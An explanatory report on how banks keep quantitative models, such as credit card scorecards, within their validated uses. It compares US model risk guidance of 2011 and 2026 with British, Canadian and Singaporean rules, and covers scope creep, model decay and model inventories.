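# Keeping AI models within the uses they were validated for: bank model governance and general-purpose AI

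## Models, validation and how use spreads beyond approval

Model governance is the part of risk management in which a bank decides what each of its quantitative models is for, tests the model for that purpose and keeps people from using it for other things. Banks rely on models to approve loans, value securities and decide how much capital to hold. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the main US guidance on governing these models. In April 2026 they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, replaced it. Keeping a model within its intended uses is harder with general-purpose AI, such as large language models, which companies sell without one fixed use.

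### A scorecard and its approved use

A bank that issues credit cards might use a scorecard to estimate each applicant's chance of default within a year. A scorecard is a table that assigns points to an applicant's traits, which are added up to give a score. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of its manual for examiners of card lenders with text from March 2007, describes the usual way to build one. Analysts collect past accounts and split them into good and bad, where a bad account might be one that fell 90 days behind. A normal sample has at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 applicants the bank turned down. The analysts have to infer how the rejected applicants would have paid. They then look for the traits that best separate good accounts from bad, such as existing debt or time at the current address, and assign points to each possible answer. The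 bank picks a cut-off score and declines everyone below it.

A score only ranks applicants. To estimate the chance of default, the bank needs an odds chart, which lists the share of accounts that go bad at each score, and it has to correct that chart against its own experience. In the FDIC's example, a credit bureau's chart shows that 1 in 20 customers at a given score goes bad, while the bank is seeing 5 in 20.

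The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) ("the 2011 guidance") defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A model's three components are input (for the scorecard, the application form and credit bureau file), processing (the points table) and reporting (the score or default estimate that reaches a loan officer). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) ("the 2026 guidance") narrows the definition to "complex" methods and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as producing output). A statistically fitted scorecard should count as a model under either text.

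A model's approved use is the purpose, population, products and decisions for which validators have tested it and the bank has cleared it. For this scorecard, the approved use might be to accept or decline people in the bank's home region who apply for its standard card, based on their estimated chance of default in the first twelve months. If any of those terms changes, the bank is using the model in a way it hasn't tested.

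### What validators check

Validation is independent checking, before and after deployment, that a model works as expected for a stated use. "Independent" means that the checkers did not build the model and have no stake in whether it passes. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the version of the 2011 text it adopted in 2017, lists three core elements of validation.

Validators review the model's design by reading the analysts' documentation, asking why they chose these traits and not others, and comparing the people in the sample with the people who now apply. Once the model is running, they monitor whether the data still arrive complete and correct, whether the mix of applicants has changed, and how often loan officers override the score. Monitoring also includes checking that any extension of the model beyond its original scope is valid. Validators also compare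 estimates with outcomes. The best-known way to do this is back-testing, which compares forecasts with what happened in a period that the analysts did not use to build the model.

The scorecard forecasts default within twelve months, so the bank can't complete that last comparison, the back-test, for any group of new customers until a year after they open their accounts. The OCC's bulletin *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) says a borrower's quality usually takes up to 18 to 24 months to become apparent. Until then the bank mostly has indirect signs, chiefly whether new applicants still resemble the old ones.

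Validation applies only to a stated use, for two reasons. First, a scorecard's points reflect how certain people behaved with a certain product in certain years, and the same pattern may not hold elsewhere. Second, the right test depends on the use. The Federal Reserve and OCC observe that precision and accuracy matter for a model that forecasts values, while the power to discriminate matters for one that ranks risks. A scorecard can therefore pass as a way to rank applicants but fail as a forecast of next year's losses.

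### Sound models, wrongly used

The agencies give two main sources of model risk, their term for the harm that can follow from decisions based on model output. A model may be faulty because of bad data, a wrong formula or a coding error, or it may be sound but misused. They add that the risk grows when a bank uses a model outside the environment it was designed for. Banks do this "intentionally" when they apply an existing model to new products or markets, and "inadvertently" when market conditions or customer behaviour change. The 2026 guidance keeps the warning that a sound model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

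Scope creep is the spread of a model's use beyond its approved use, whether deliberate or unnoticed. The nearest established term in scholarship is function creep, which *The concept of function creep* (2021) defines as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. The word "imperceptibly" fits much of the scope creep in banking, but not all of it. A bank may knowingly score car buyers with a credit card scorecard, perhaps because it doesn't think the change matters. If someone had proposed that use beforehand, it would have been an extension, which is a new use of an existing model that the bank can review before it starts.

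Use can outrun approval by three routes.

**A new population or product.** Suppose the bank starts offering its card to students, or uses the scorecard for car loan applicants. Two years at the same address may suggest that a forty-year-old is settled but reveal very little about a student, yet the scorecard gives both the same points. In a 1997 bulletin to banks, the OCC said its examiners had recently found scorecards used for products, groups of applicants and regions they weren't developed for, with no check that they worked there. The OCC didn't say how many banks did this, so the bulletin is evidence that the practice existed, but not of how common it was. The OCC gave the example of a lender using a model built on business loans under $250,000 to score applicants for $1 million loans. It also noted that a scorecard tailored to a bank's own customers may be more accurate in its home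 market but predict poorly outside it. A bank entering a new market has no repayment data there, which makes it tempting to reuse an existing model. The OCC accepted this as a temporary second-best if the bank first analysed whether the two markets were alike.

A model's use can spread when its output feeds a new decision. For example, the team that sets credit limits may start using a score already stored in a database. The model and the applicants are the same, but the score estimates whether a customer will default, not how much the bank will then lose. If two customers each have a 2% chance of default, but one would owe $1,000 at that point and the other $10,000, the expected losses are $20 and $200, assuming the bank recovers nothing. The FDIC says that credit scoring predicts the probability of default well but generally not the size of losses. It also lists the size of the credit line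 among the factors that determine how an account turns out. A score used to set the limit therefore also influences the outcome it is supposed to forecast. Lenders have separate scores for collections, expected revenue and the likelihood that someone answers a mailing, because each is a different outcome.

This route is probably the hardest for a model's validators to notice. Their reports on card approvals could look fine for years while another department relies on the number for a purpose the validators never tested. That department may not report the problem either. The 2011 guidance notes that users are less likely to challenge a result that works to their advantage.

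Credit scores have spread this way well beyond banks. *The Off-Label Use of Consumer Credit Ratings* (Rona-Tas, 2017) borrows a phrase from medicine for their use by American car insurers, landlords and employers, and describes two ways this use does harm. The first is that errors in a person's file carry over into each new use. Write the person's recorded traits as X + m, where X is the truth and m is a mistake in the file. A lender's score is then b(X + m) plus some prediction error, where b stands for the weights on the traits. An insurer that works from the same file with its own weights, b′, gets b′X + b′m plus its own prediction error, so changing the weights doesn't remove the mistake. For a large lender, such mistakes roughly cancel out across thousands of customers, but the person with the faulty file is affected by the same mistake at the bank, the insurer and the landlord. The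 second is feedback. Someone who loses a job offer over a low score finds it harder to pay their debts, and the score falls again. Rona-Tas notes that this makes the score a better predictor, so a purely statistical check could rate the score more highly because of the harm it causes.

Off-label use in this sense is wider than scope creep because it includes new uses that have been validated. An insurer validates a new use of credit data when it tests the data against its own claims and approves the result, whether or not that use is fair. Scope creep occurs when, for example, a bank department uses an existing score for a new purpose without such testing and approval.

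**The world can change while the use stays the same.** A bank may go on scoring the same kinds of applicants for the same card while the meaning of the inputs changes, without anyone deciding to use the model differently. This happened during the Covid-19 pandemic, when many American borrowers got forbearance, or permission to pause payments, and credit files recorded the paused payments as if the borrowers had made them. Surane, in *Fed: Almighty credit score isn't as reliable POST-COVID*, reports a Federal Reserve analysis in which the scores of homeowners in mortgage forbearance rose by 14 points on average, against 7 for other borrowers. Card delinquencies then began to rise at the end of 2021, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency* (2023). Lenders don't seem to have taken the higher scores at face value, at least early on.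 A Federal Reserve note from April 2021 found no sign that they had made credit substantially more available to borrowers in forbearance.

Customers can also change their behaviour in response to a model. In interviews with Kenyan lenders for *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a data scientist at a large bank described customers who had worked out that a busy account raised their credit limit. In response, the bank capped how much such activity could raise the limit, and based 85% of the final score on credit bureau data and only 15% on its internal score.

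### Scope creep and lost accuracy

Every scorecard loses accuracy as it ages, meaning that the gap between its estimates and actual outcomes widens. Scope creep is a separate problem, in which people use a model for something the bank hasn't approved. Either can occur without the other. A card scorecard might rank students well, but using it for them without approval would still be scope creep. The scorecard might also lose accuracy while everyone uses it exactly as approved.

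Statisticians describe this decay in terms of dataset shift, which *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) defines as a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on, or P_train(y, x) ≠ P_test(y, x), where x is an applicant's traits and y is whether the applicant defaults. In covariate shift, the mix of applicants changes, but applicants with given traits are as likely to default as before. In concept shift, that likelihood changes.

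The mix of borrowers and the risk of lending to a given borrower can change at the same time, and each change can hide the other, as happened after the 2008 financial crisis. Banks tightened their lending, so the remaining borrowers with low credit scores were better risks in other respects, and their default rate fell. Meanwhile, the weak economy made any given borrower more likely to default. *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (2025) separates the two effects for borrowers with scores below 706 in 2010. A model built on pre-crisis data predicted that 2.4% of them would default, but 2.77% did. A bank watching only the falling default rate would have thought its model was, if anything, too cautious.

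How much such a miss matters depends on how the model is used. The OCC describes a scorecard on which the odds at a score of 200 have fallen from 60 good accounts for every bad one to 30, with a parallel fall at every other score. Out of 10,000 accounts at that score, the number of bad ones rises from about 164 to about 323. The scorecard still ranks applicants correctly, so a bank that uses it only to select the better ones can keep using it, perhaps with a higher cut-off. A bank that also uses it to set interest rates now charges for only about half the risk it bears. If the odds also start to vary less from one score to the next, the scorecard is ranking applicants less well, and even its original use is in doubt.

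Scope creep and model decay overlap when the world changes. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank whose market has moved is using its model outside the design environment, even though nobody did anything. Whether this counts as scope creep or decay depends on how the bank worded the approval, and looser wording means more creep is treated as decay. For example, if the approved population is "card applicants", it includes people in forbearance, and the bank has an accuracy problem. If the approval specifies "card applicants whose credit files show payments actually made", using the model on people in forbearance is an unapproved use.

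The remedies also differ. A bank can often repair a drifted odds chart by recalibrating it, but recalibration won't help if the limits team is using a score it shouldn't use, and the bank won't discover this misuse from better statistics on defaults.

### From validation to use

US supervisors began to address model use gradually. The OCC's *Model Validation* (2000) dealt mainly with checking models, although the agency had already seen banks seriously harmed by "an overly broad interpretation of model results". In 2011, joint guidance replaced that bulletin and widened the subject from validation to include development, use and governance (OCC, 2011). The FDIC adopted the text in 2017. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with a shorter, non-binding text, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 scorecard bulletin the same day. In 2026 the OCC also gave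 its examiners a separate framework for AI, whose first listed component is "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use" (OCC, 2026).

A bank that wants to keep the scorecard within its approved use also has to start with that component. It writes down what the scorecard is for and where it must not be used. When someone proposes to score students or car buyers, reviewers check the proposal against that record before the new use begins. The bank then has to find out who is actually using the score, and for what, and stop any unapproved use.

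## What bank supervisors require and how far it binds

How much of this work a bank must do depends on which country's supervisors oversee it. In the United States it also depends on the date, because the 2026 guidance is looser than the 2011 guidance. Britain's current rules took effect in 2024, while Canada's new ones start in May 2027 and Singapore's in October 2027. All of these documents set out supervisors' expectations and none is a statute, so they bind a bank only as far as its supervisor is willing to act when the bank falls short.

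### The US texts of 2011 and 2026

The two US texts compare as follows on the points that matter most for keeping a model within its approved use.

| Point | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New use of an existing model | The bank verifies that any extension beyond the original scope is valid | The bank considers additional analysis of the new use and reviews its existing controls |
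| Regular review | Every model, at least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Independence of validators | They generally neither build nor use the model, and have no stake in the result | They have "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
| Authority to restrict use | Control staff should have it | The text gives it to nobody by name |
| Definition of a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates by applying theory | Only "complex" methods of this kind |
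| Banks covered | All, in proportion to size and model use | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Non-compliance | The text refers to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism |

The agencies have mostly become less firm about new uses. They still warn that using a model beyond its intended purpose "introduces additional uncertainty and risk". But the 2011 text called for a bank to establish that the new use was valid, while the Federal Reserve's 2026 text calls only for it to consider further analysis. A bank that wants to score students with its credit card scorecard could consider more testing, decide against it, review its controls and still comply with the wording.

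Both texts allow a bank to use a model before validation is complete. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC accepted this where a lack of data or some other limitation made validation infeasible, and noted that this was especially likely when a bank applied an existing model to a new use. The bank then had to document the gap, tell users and senior managers about it, and add other controls. The 2026 text gives "an urgent business need" as an example of a reason to use a model early, and a sales department can nearly always claim one. The bank should still tell the people concerned and decide on controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

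The yearly review in the 2011 text could simply affirm earlier validation work, but someone still had to check whether each model was working as intended. This gave the bank a regular chance to notice that a model's use had spread. Under the 2026 text, the timing of reviews depends on factors such as the model's purpose and how often it changes. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance didn't require annual model validation.

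The 2026 text puts more weight on materiality, meaning how much depends on a model. A bank judges this from the model's exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects, and from the importance of its purpose. If a model is immaterial, the bank can limit itself to identifying it, monitoring its performance and watching for conditions that would make it material. The last task matters for scope creep because a model can become material without anyone altering it. For example, a score built to choose who receives advertising might be immaterial, but it becomes material if another team starts using it to set credit limits.

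The guidance on independence changed less than the table suggests. The 2011 text let developers and users do some validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically, and independence was to be judged by "actions and outcomes". The 2026 text similarly puts the rigour of a review above the structure of the bank's risk department. It omits the 2011 text's practical advice, such as tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews.

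Removing the sentence on authority to restrict use probably matters more. The 2011 text said control staff should have the power to restrict models and monitor any limits. It also made exceptions to normal validation temporary and called for internal auditors to check records of model use. The 2026 text keeps the broader idea of effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model or its use changed. A validator could argue that this standing includes the power to block a use, but could no longer cite a sentence that says so.

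The narrower definition leaves more tools outside the process. In 2011 the agencies described spreadsheets and improvised databases that staff build to produce estimates as "particularly prone to model risk". The simplest of these no longer count as models, although a spreadsheet that runs a complex statistical method still seems to count. A bank has to use its own governance to determine the controls for anything outside the definition or the scope, including generative AI.

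The agencies also now ask less about models that a bank buys. In 2011 they called for vendors to say where the use of their product "may be problematic". The 2026 text omits this, though the agencies still ask banks to check that a vendor's model remains fit for purpose.

### The remaining hook

Even the 2011 guidance was formally nonbinding, but its references to supervisory expectations left banks unsure how examiners would treat a departure from it, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The 2026 text settles this in the banks' favour. It sets no enforceable standards, and non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", meaning formal findings that examiners tell a bank to correct.

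The agencies qualify this promise in a footnote, where they reserve the right to act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". An unsafe or unsound practice is, broadly, imprudent conduct that exposes a bank to an abnormal risk of loss, and federal law lets the agencies order a bank to stop it. In the notice to banks in FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the promise is that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism, while the OCC's bulletin omits "alone". Because of the footnote, this difference probably has little practical effect.

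Examiners may find it harder to challenge a bank over an untested new use of a model. Suppose a bank with $40 billion in assets lends students $50 million on credit cards, using its ordinary scorecard without checking that it works for them. The bank expects to lose 2% of the money and loses 6%. The unexpected loss is 4% of the loans, or $2 million, which is 0.005% of the bank's assets. In 2015 an examiner could have pointed to the text calling for the bank to verify the new use. Today the examiner would have to argue that the practice is unsafe or unsound, which is hard to do over $2 million unless the bank turns out not to check new uses anywhere. The other ground for objecting, a violation of law, applies only if the misuse breaks a specific rule, such as a ban on discrimination in lending.

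A smaller bank would usually fall outside the guidance. The Federal Reserve's cover letter to the 2011 guidance set no asset threshold, and when the FDIC adopted the text in 2017, it expected to exempt most banks with less than $1 billion in assets. The agencies now expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers link that figure to the OCC's cutoff for community banks. A smaller bank may still be covered if it relies on many complex models or has moved beyond traditional community banking.

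### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Britain's rules are the most explicit about use beyond a model's purpose. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set them out in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually called SS1/23, which has applied since 17 May 2024. SS1/23 covers UK-incorporated banks, building societies and certain investment firms, but only those with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Its definition of a model resembles the 2011 US one, except that the output may be qualitative. The principles apply regardless of technology and don't exclude generative AI.

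SS1/23 makes model users accountable for keeping to the model's intended purpose. As part of regular monitoring, the bank has to assess whether anyone has used the model beyond that purpose and whether the results were acceptable. Validators need enough standing in the bank to report inappropriate use promptly.

The PRA also accepts that banks will sometimes use models outside their purpose. For material models, it classes such use as an "exception", along with the use of unapproved or unvalidated models. An exception must be temporary and have senior management's support, and the bank must adjust the model's output to allow for the added uncertainty. This is stricter than the 2026 US text, but the monitoring requirement has a weakness. A department that has used a score without approval for a year can point to its good results, but these don't show much if the economy was strong.

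Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes a different approach, based on a model's risk rating. Its *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers and the branches of foreign banks. OSFI first proposed a twelve-month lead time but moved the date after some institutions asked for three years. Until May 2027, an older version applies only to deposit-taking institutions, according to Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release updates for capital adequacy model risk management*. The new guideline expressly includes AI and machine learning. It also covers any model that processes data into results, whereas the old one covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, according to DWW's *New guidance for AI models financial sector take effect May 2027*.

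When a model's use changes materially, OSFI expects the institution to update the model's rating. The rating determines how closely reviewers examine the model and how senior its approver must be. If a bank approved a score only for deciding which applicants to accept and then began using it to set credit limits, the rating might rise and a more senior committee might have to approve the change. Monitoring includes checking that the model is still within its original scope, and the bank's model register has to list each model's approved uses.

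OSFI's list of events that should prompt a fresh review also has a gap. It includes changes to the algorithm and significant changes in the data, but not a new use of an unchanged model. The list is only a set of examples, so a bank could add new uses. A bank that followed it literally might re-rate the model and leave the review until the next scheduled date.

Singapore's guidelines are final, but banks don't have to meet them yet. Tan's (2026) *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank, issued them on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Institutions should meet the first part from 7 October 2027 and the rest by 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* says the first part covers oversight and risk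 management systems and the second covers controls over an AI system's life cycle. MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on further guidance about agents.

The controls for changes of use seem to belong mainly to the second part. The MAS announcement of the November 2025 draft, carried by Mondo Visione, listed monitoring and change management among them, to be applied in proportion to the risk of each use. The draft also treated AI as a model, a system or a use case. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* explains a use case as the specific real-world context in which an institution applies the model or system. Under that definition, moving a model to a new context creates a new use case even if the model stays the same. Institutions also remain accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for them, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*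 (2026) reports.

Neither SS1/23 nor E-23 sets a fine for a bank that falls short. In Britain, a bank has to assess itself against SS1/23's principles every year, draw up plans to fix any shortcomings and show both to its board. It has to give them to the PRA only on request. It also has to give overall responsibility to a named senior manager. OSFI expects an institution to take remedial action when a model carries more risk than the institution has decided to accept. Breaching a MAS guideline isn't in itself an offence, but MAS can count it against an institution when assessing its risk. These arrangements are less strict than the EU's regime for capital models, under which a bank needs its supervisor's permission before certain new uses. But the US agencies have promised that falling short will bring no criticism, and neither the PRA nor OSFI has done so.

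### The argument over the looser US approach

The US agencies defend the change mainly on grounds of proportionality, saying that practices which suit one bank may be "inappropriate and ineffective" at another. They also say the 2026 text reflects fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm that advises banks, adds that the change should reduce compliance costs and let banks focus on where the risk is. Neither the firm's memo nor the OCC's bulletin estimates the savings.

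Banks might care because dropping annual reviews of immaterial models could free staff for other work. A bank with 1,500 models that spends 20 hours a year reviewing each one would need 30,000 hours, or about 17 full-time staff at 1,800 hours each. If 1,000 of the models are immaterial and the bank stops reviewing them every year, about 11 of those staff could work on the 500 that matter. Many of the dropped reviews may have been box-ticking anyway, since the 2011 text allowed a reviewer to simply confirm the previous year's conclusion. The saving shrinks if the bank takes seriously its duty to notice when an immaterial model becomes material, because someone then has to track who uses it.

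The case against the change is mostly that it weakens examiners' ability to make banks fix problems. In October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism. The senator warned that those policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator was concerned about cyber risk and objected to the limits on supervisory criticism in general, rather than specifically defending the 2011 model guidance. But the same concern applies to model misuse, because if examiners can raise a problem only once it threatens the bank, they will tend to find misused models late.

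Validators may also lose influence. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote in 2011 that challenge may fail if the people making it lack the influence to make sure someone acts on it. The PRA still takes this view, saying that the effectiveness of a bank's control staff depends partly on their authority, for example to restrict the use of models. A validator who wants to stop a profitable new use is usually arguing with colleagues who earn the bank money. Under the 2011 text, the validator could warn them that examiners would expect the new use to be verified. That warning is weaker now, though a bank's own policies can still give validators a veto.

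The argument from proportion is a convincing case for a size threshold, less work on immaterial models and an end to automatic yearly reviews, but it doesn't require a promise not to criticise. OSFI scales its expectations to an institution's size and risk, and the PRA limited SS1/23 to firms with approved capital models, but both can still object when a bank falls short. The promise is meant for a separate purpose, to stop examiners from treating every detail of the guidance as a rule. The FDIC's version, with the word "alone", would also do this, but would leave examiners freer to cite a bank's departures from the guidance as part of a larger case.

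The 2026 text is less than eight months old, so it's too early to tell how many banks will relax their controls. A large US group whose British subsidiary uses its own models to calculate its capital requirements must still satisfy the PRA, and may find it simpler to keep one strict process for the whole group. Purely domestic banks don't have this reason to keep their controls strict.

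## Recording what a model is approved for

Nobody can show that a department misused a model unless the bank recorded beforehand what it had approved the model for. Banks keep that record in a model inventory, a register of their models with each one's purpose, owner, restrictions and validation dates. From 2011 to April 2026, US banks had a federal list of what to include. The Federal Reserve's 2026 text drops the list, calls a comprehensive inventory "common industry practice" and lets each bank choose the fields, as long as they hold enough information to understand the risks. The fields on the 2011 list are still a good starting point.

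### The fields of an entry

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to put one party in charge of a firm-wide model inventory, even where departments kept their own. They wanted it to include models under development and recently retired ones. Retired models belong there because a team may keep using a model's scores long after the bank has stopped checking the model.

The fields that matter most for scope creep are the model's purpose and products, and its "actual or expected usage". When the usage doesn't match the purpose and products, someone is using the model outside its intended use. But a bank can fill in the usage field with the use it expects, which will always match the purpose. The Prudential Regulation Authority avoids this in SS1/23 by having firms compare a model's intended use with its actual use.

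The remaining 2011 fields cover:

- restrictions on use
- the type and source of inputs, including any other models that feed this one
- outputs and their intended use
- the people responsible for development and validation
- whether the model is working properly, when it last changed, and any exceptions to policy
- dates of completed and planned validation
- the period for which the bank expects the model to stay valid

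The period of validity is useful because approval expires on a known date unless someone renews it, and continued use after that date is a breach.

The OCC's 2021 handbook for examiners suggested more fields, such as the model's version, its known limitations and its users by title or group. A list of users makes it much easier to spot a team that shouldn't be using the model. The OCC withdrew the handbook in April 2026 along with the 2011 guidance.

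A full entry for the credit card scorecard might look like this at an invented bank that cleared it in February 2026.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Identifier and version | CC-014, version 3, built in-house |
| Status | In use since 1 March 2026 |
| Purpose and product | Estimate the chance that a new standard-card customer falls 90 days behind within 12 months |
| Approved use | Accept or decline applications for the standard card |
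| Actual usage | Card approvals team, about 4,000 applications a month; owner last confirmed this in September 2026 |
| Restrictions on use | Home-region applicants who are not full-time students; credit lines up to $10,000; applications dated 1 March 2026 to 29 February 2028; not for setting credit limits, pricing or collections |
| Inputs and upstream models | Application form; credit bureau file; bureau score (a vendor's model, entry V-003) |
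| Outputs and intended use | Score, for comparison with the cut-off; default estimate, for the loan officer's information only |
| Approved downstream models | None |
| Owner and users | Head of card lending; card approvals team |
| Developer and validator | Retail analytics; model validation group |
| Materiality | High: $400 million of card balances |
| Known limitations | Built on accounts opened from 2022 to 2024, very few of them held by students |
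| Condition | Within performance thresholds in October 2026; last changed February 2026 |
| Exceptions to policy | None |
| Validation | Completed 12 February 2026; next due May 2027, when the first customers have a full year of payments |
| Expected validity | Until 29 February 2028 |

The bank can use this entry to recognise a breach without any statistics. If the credit limits team starts using the score, the team is not a listed user and is making a decision that the entry rules out. The line on known limitations explains why the bank excluded students. Without it, a new manager might assume the restriction is outdated and delete it.

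Suppose the bank then adjusts the points table to suit students. Under the 2011 guidance, any variation that warrants its own validation gets its own entry, with cross-references to the other variations. An entry has room for only one validation date and one status, so if the student version shared CC-014's entry, it would seem to have passed validation in February 2026, before it existed. The cross-reference helps validators who find a coding error in the original trace it to the student version, which probably has the same error.

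This rule doesn't cover a new use of an unchanged model, because that involves no variation. To cover new uses, the entry needs a list of approved uses, as OSFI expects, and nobody should add to the list without a review.

### Restrictions that someone can check

Suppose the restriction had instead read "for retail credit decisions". The table compares what this wording and the sample entry would each catch.

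| What someone does with the scorecard | "For retail credit decisions" | Sample entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores a small business | Catches it | Catches it (product) |
| Scores a car loan applicant | Misses it | Catches it (product) |
| Scores a student for the standard card | Misses it | Catches it (applicant type) |
| Approves a $25,000 credit line | Misses it | Catches it (loan size) |
| Scores an application in June 2028 | Misses it | Catches it (date range) |
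| Sets an existing customer's credit limit | Misses it | Catches it (named decision) |
| Scores someone whose credit file shows paused payments as paid | Misses it | Misses it |

The vague wording would rule out only the small business loan. Everything else in the table is arguably a retail credit decision, and the department that wants to use the model will make that argument. The detailed entry still misses the applicant with paused payments, because its terms don't mention how the credit file records a payment. A bank probably wouldn't think to add that until something like the pandemic showed why it mattered.

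Software can check most of these terms (the product, applicant type, amount and date) against the application. It can't check the named decision that way, because the score looks the same whichever team reads it. To check that, the bank has to monitor who requests the score and what they do with it.

The figures in a restriction also need a reason behind them, or people they inconvenience will get them changed. One such reason is the model's operating boundaries, which the PRA defines as the range of the sample data that developers used to estimate the model. If the scorecard's sample contains no credit lines above $10,000, it provides no evidence about larger ones, and the approval should not cover them. The PRA's definition also includes how applicants' traits vary together, which separate limits on each trait don't capture. For example, the sample may contain many people with high incomes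 and many who moved house last month, but hardly anyone who fits both descriptions. Such a person would still pass a separate check on each trait.

Tight restrictions create more work for loan officers. If 2% of the 4,000 monthly applicants want more than $10,000, loan officers must judge 80 applications a month without the score. A manager with that queue will ask for waivers, and if the bank grants them routinely, the precise restriction will limit the model's use about as little as the vague one.

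### Materiality tiers and their blind spot

A bank with hundreds of models can't examine them all equally often, so it sorts them into tiers. Under SS1/23, each model gets one rating for materiality and another for complexity, which can include how hard the model is to explain. A model's tier determines how often validators reassess it. Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey 2025* (2025), which covers 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa, found that banks validate 39% of their models every year and the rest on cycles of several years.

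Tiering saves a lot of work, but a bank bases the tier on the uses it knows about. For example, the bank mails 500,000 advertisements for the card each year at 60 cents each, so the score used to choose who receives them can't waste more than $300,000 a year in postage, even if it is useless. The bank ranks the score as immaterial and reviews it every three years. A month after one of these reviews, the credit limits team starts using the score to set limits on $200 million of balances. Nothing prompts anyone to rank the model again until the next scheduled review. If those limits raise losses by one percentage point, the bank loses an extra $2 million a year, or nearly $6 million by the time of that review.

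Reassessing tiers regularly doesn't fully solve this. The PRA wants someone independent to reassess a model's tier whenever the model is revalidated, but the tier determines when revalidation happens. OSFI likewise has institutions use a model's risk rating to decide how often to reassess that rating. In both systems, a model ranked too low waits longer for the check that would correct its rank. OSFI also calls for a new rating after a material change in use, but this helps only if somebody reports the change, and the limits team may not know that the score has a rating.

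The records are also least detailed where this problem is most likely. For a model with negligible risk, OSFI requires at least an identifier, a name with a description of the model's features and use, a rating, an owner, a developer and an origin. It requires lists of approved uses and connected models only above that level. A bank could easily improve on this by recording the condition on which the low rating depends, for example "immaterial while used only to select people for mailings".

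Models that are each rated low-tier may also deserve a higher rating when considered together. PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides for senior risk managers, warns that this can happen when a bank uses identical machine-learning techniques in several countries or portfolios. The combined risk is easier to miss when every variation has its own entry, unless someone follows the cross-references and adds up the exposure.

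### What stays out of the inventory

The inventory can cover only what the bank counts as a model, so searching for entries that list CC-014 as an input can miss things that depend on the scorecard. Suppose the limits team uses a spreadsheet rule that sets the limit at $5,000 if the score is above 220. The rule is not a model under the 2026 definition and probably wasn't under the 2011 one, so it has no entry and the search won't find it.

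The OCC's handbook sensibly advised banks to keep an inventory of all quantitative tools, whether or not they count as models. That advice lapsed when the OCC withdrew the handbook. In Britain, the PRA still tells firms to consider model controls for complex decision rules that materially affect business decisions. A one-line spreadsheet rule isn't complex, though, so it would fall under the PRA's more general expectation of clearly documented controls.

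Deloitte found that a significant share of banks still leave marketing, human resources and cyber risk models outside their model risk frameworks. If the mailing score is one of these, it may not have been assigned a risk tier. Generative AI is left out even more often. According to McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*, fewer than 30% of European banks include generative and agentic AI in their model risk frameworks, although a bank may list these systems in a separate register of AI use cases.

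Entries also go out of date. The model's owner is usually responsible for keeping its entry correct, but the owner of the card scorecard works in card lending and may not know how the limits team uses the score. Large banks in Deloitte's survey keep an average of 63 fields per model and, excluding the biggest inventories, have 365 models. That makes about 23,000 fields to keep correct. If 5% of them become wrong in a year, the bank has about 1,150 errors to find, and some will be in the fields on use.

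### How complete inventories are

Three quarters of the banks in Deloitte's survey had at least 75% of their models in the inventory, and 86% had at least half. The rest had recorded fewer than half or didn't know. Medium-sized banks list 132 models on average, again excluding the biggest inventories. If that were 75% of a bank's models, it would have 176 in total, 44 of them unrecorded.

The percentages are also less reliable than they look, because a bank can't count the models it hasn't found. A bank that searches thoroughly may report a lower share than one that barely searches. Deloitte suggests that inventories grow as banks get better at identifying models and uncover risks they didn't know about. It also reports that fewer banks now name finding models as a top priority, and reads this as progress. That may be right, but the drop could also mean that some banks have lost interest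 in looking.

Banks' model inventories vary so widely in size that they can't all be counting the same things. Risk.net's *Model Risk Benchmarking*, a 2026 study of 44 banks, found some with only 25 to 74 models and one very large US bank with 2,500 to 4,999. Much of this variation reflects bank size, but Deloitte also found wide gaps among large banks, and warns that one bank may count a whole rating system as a single model while another counts each part.

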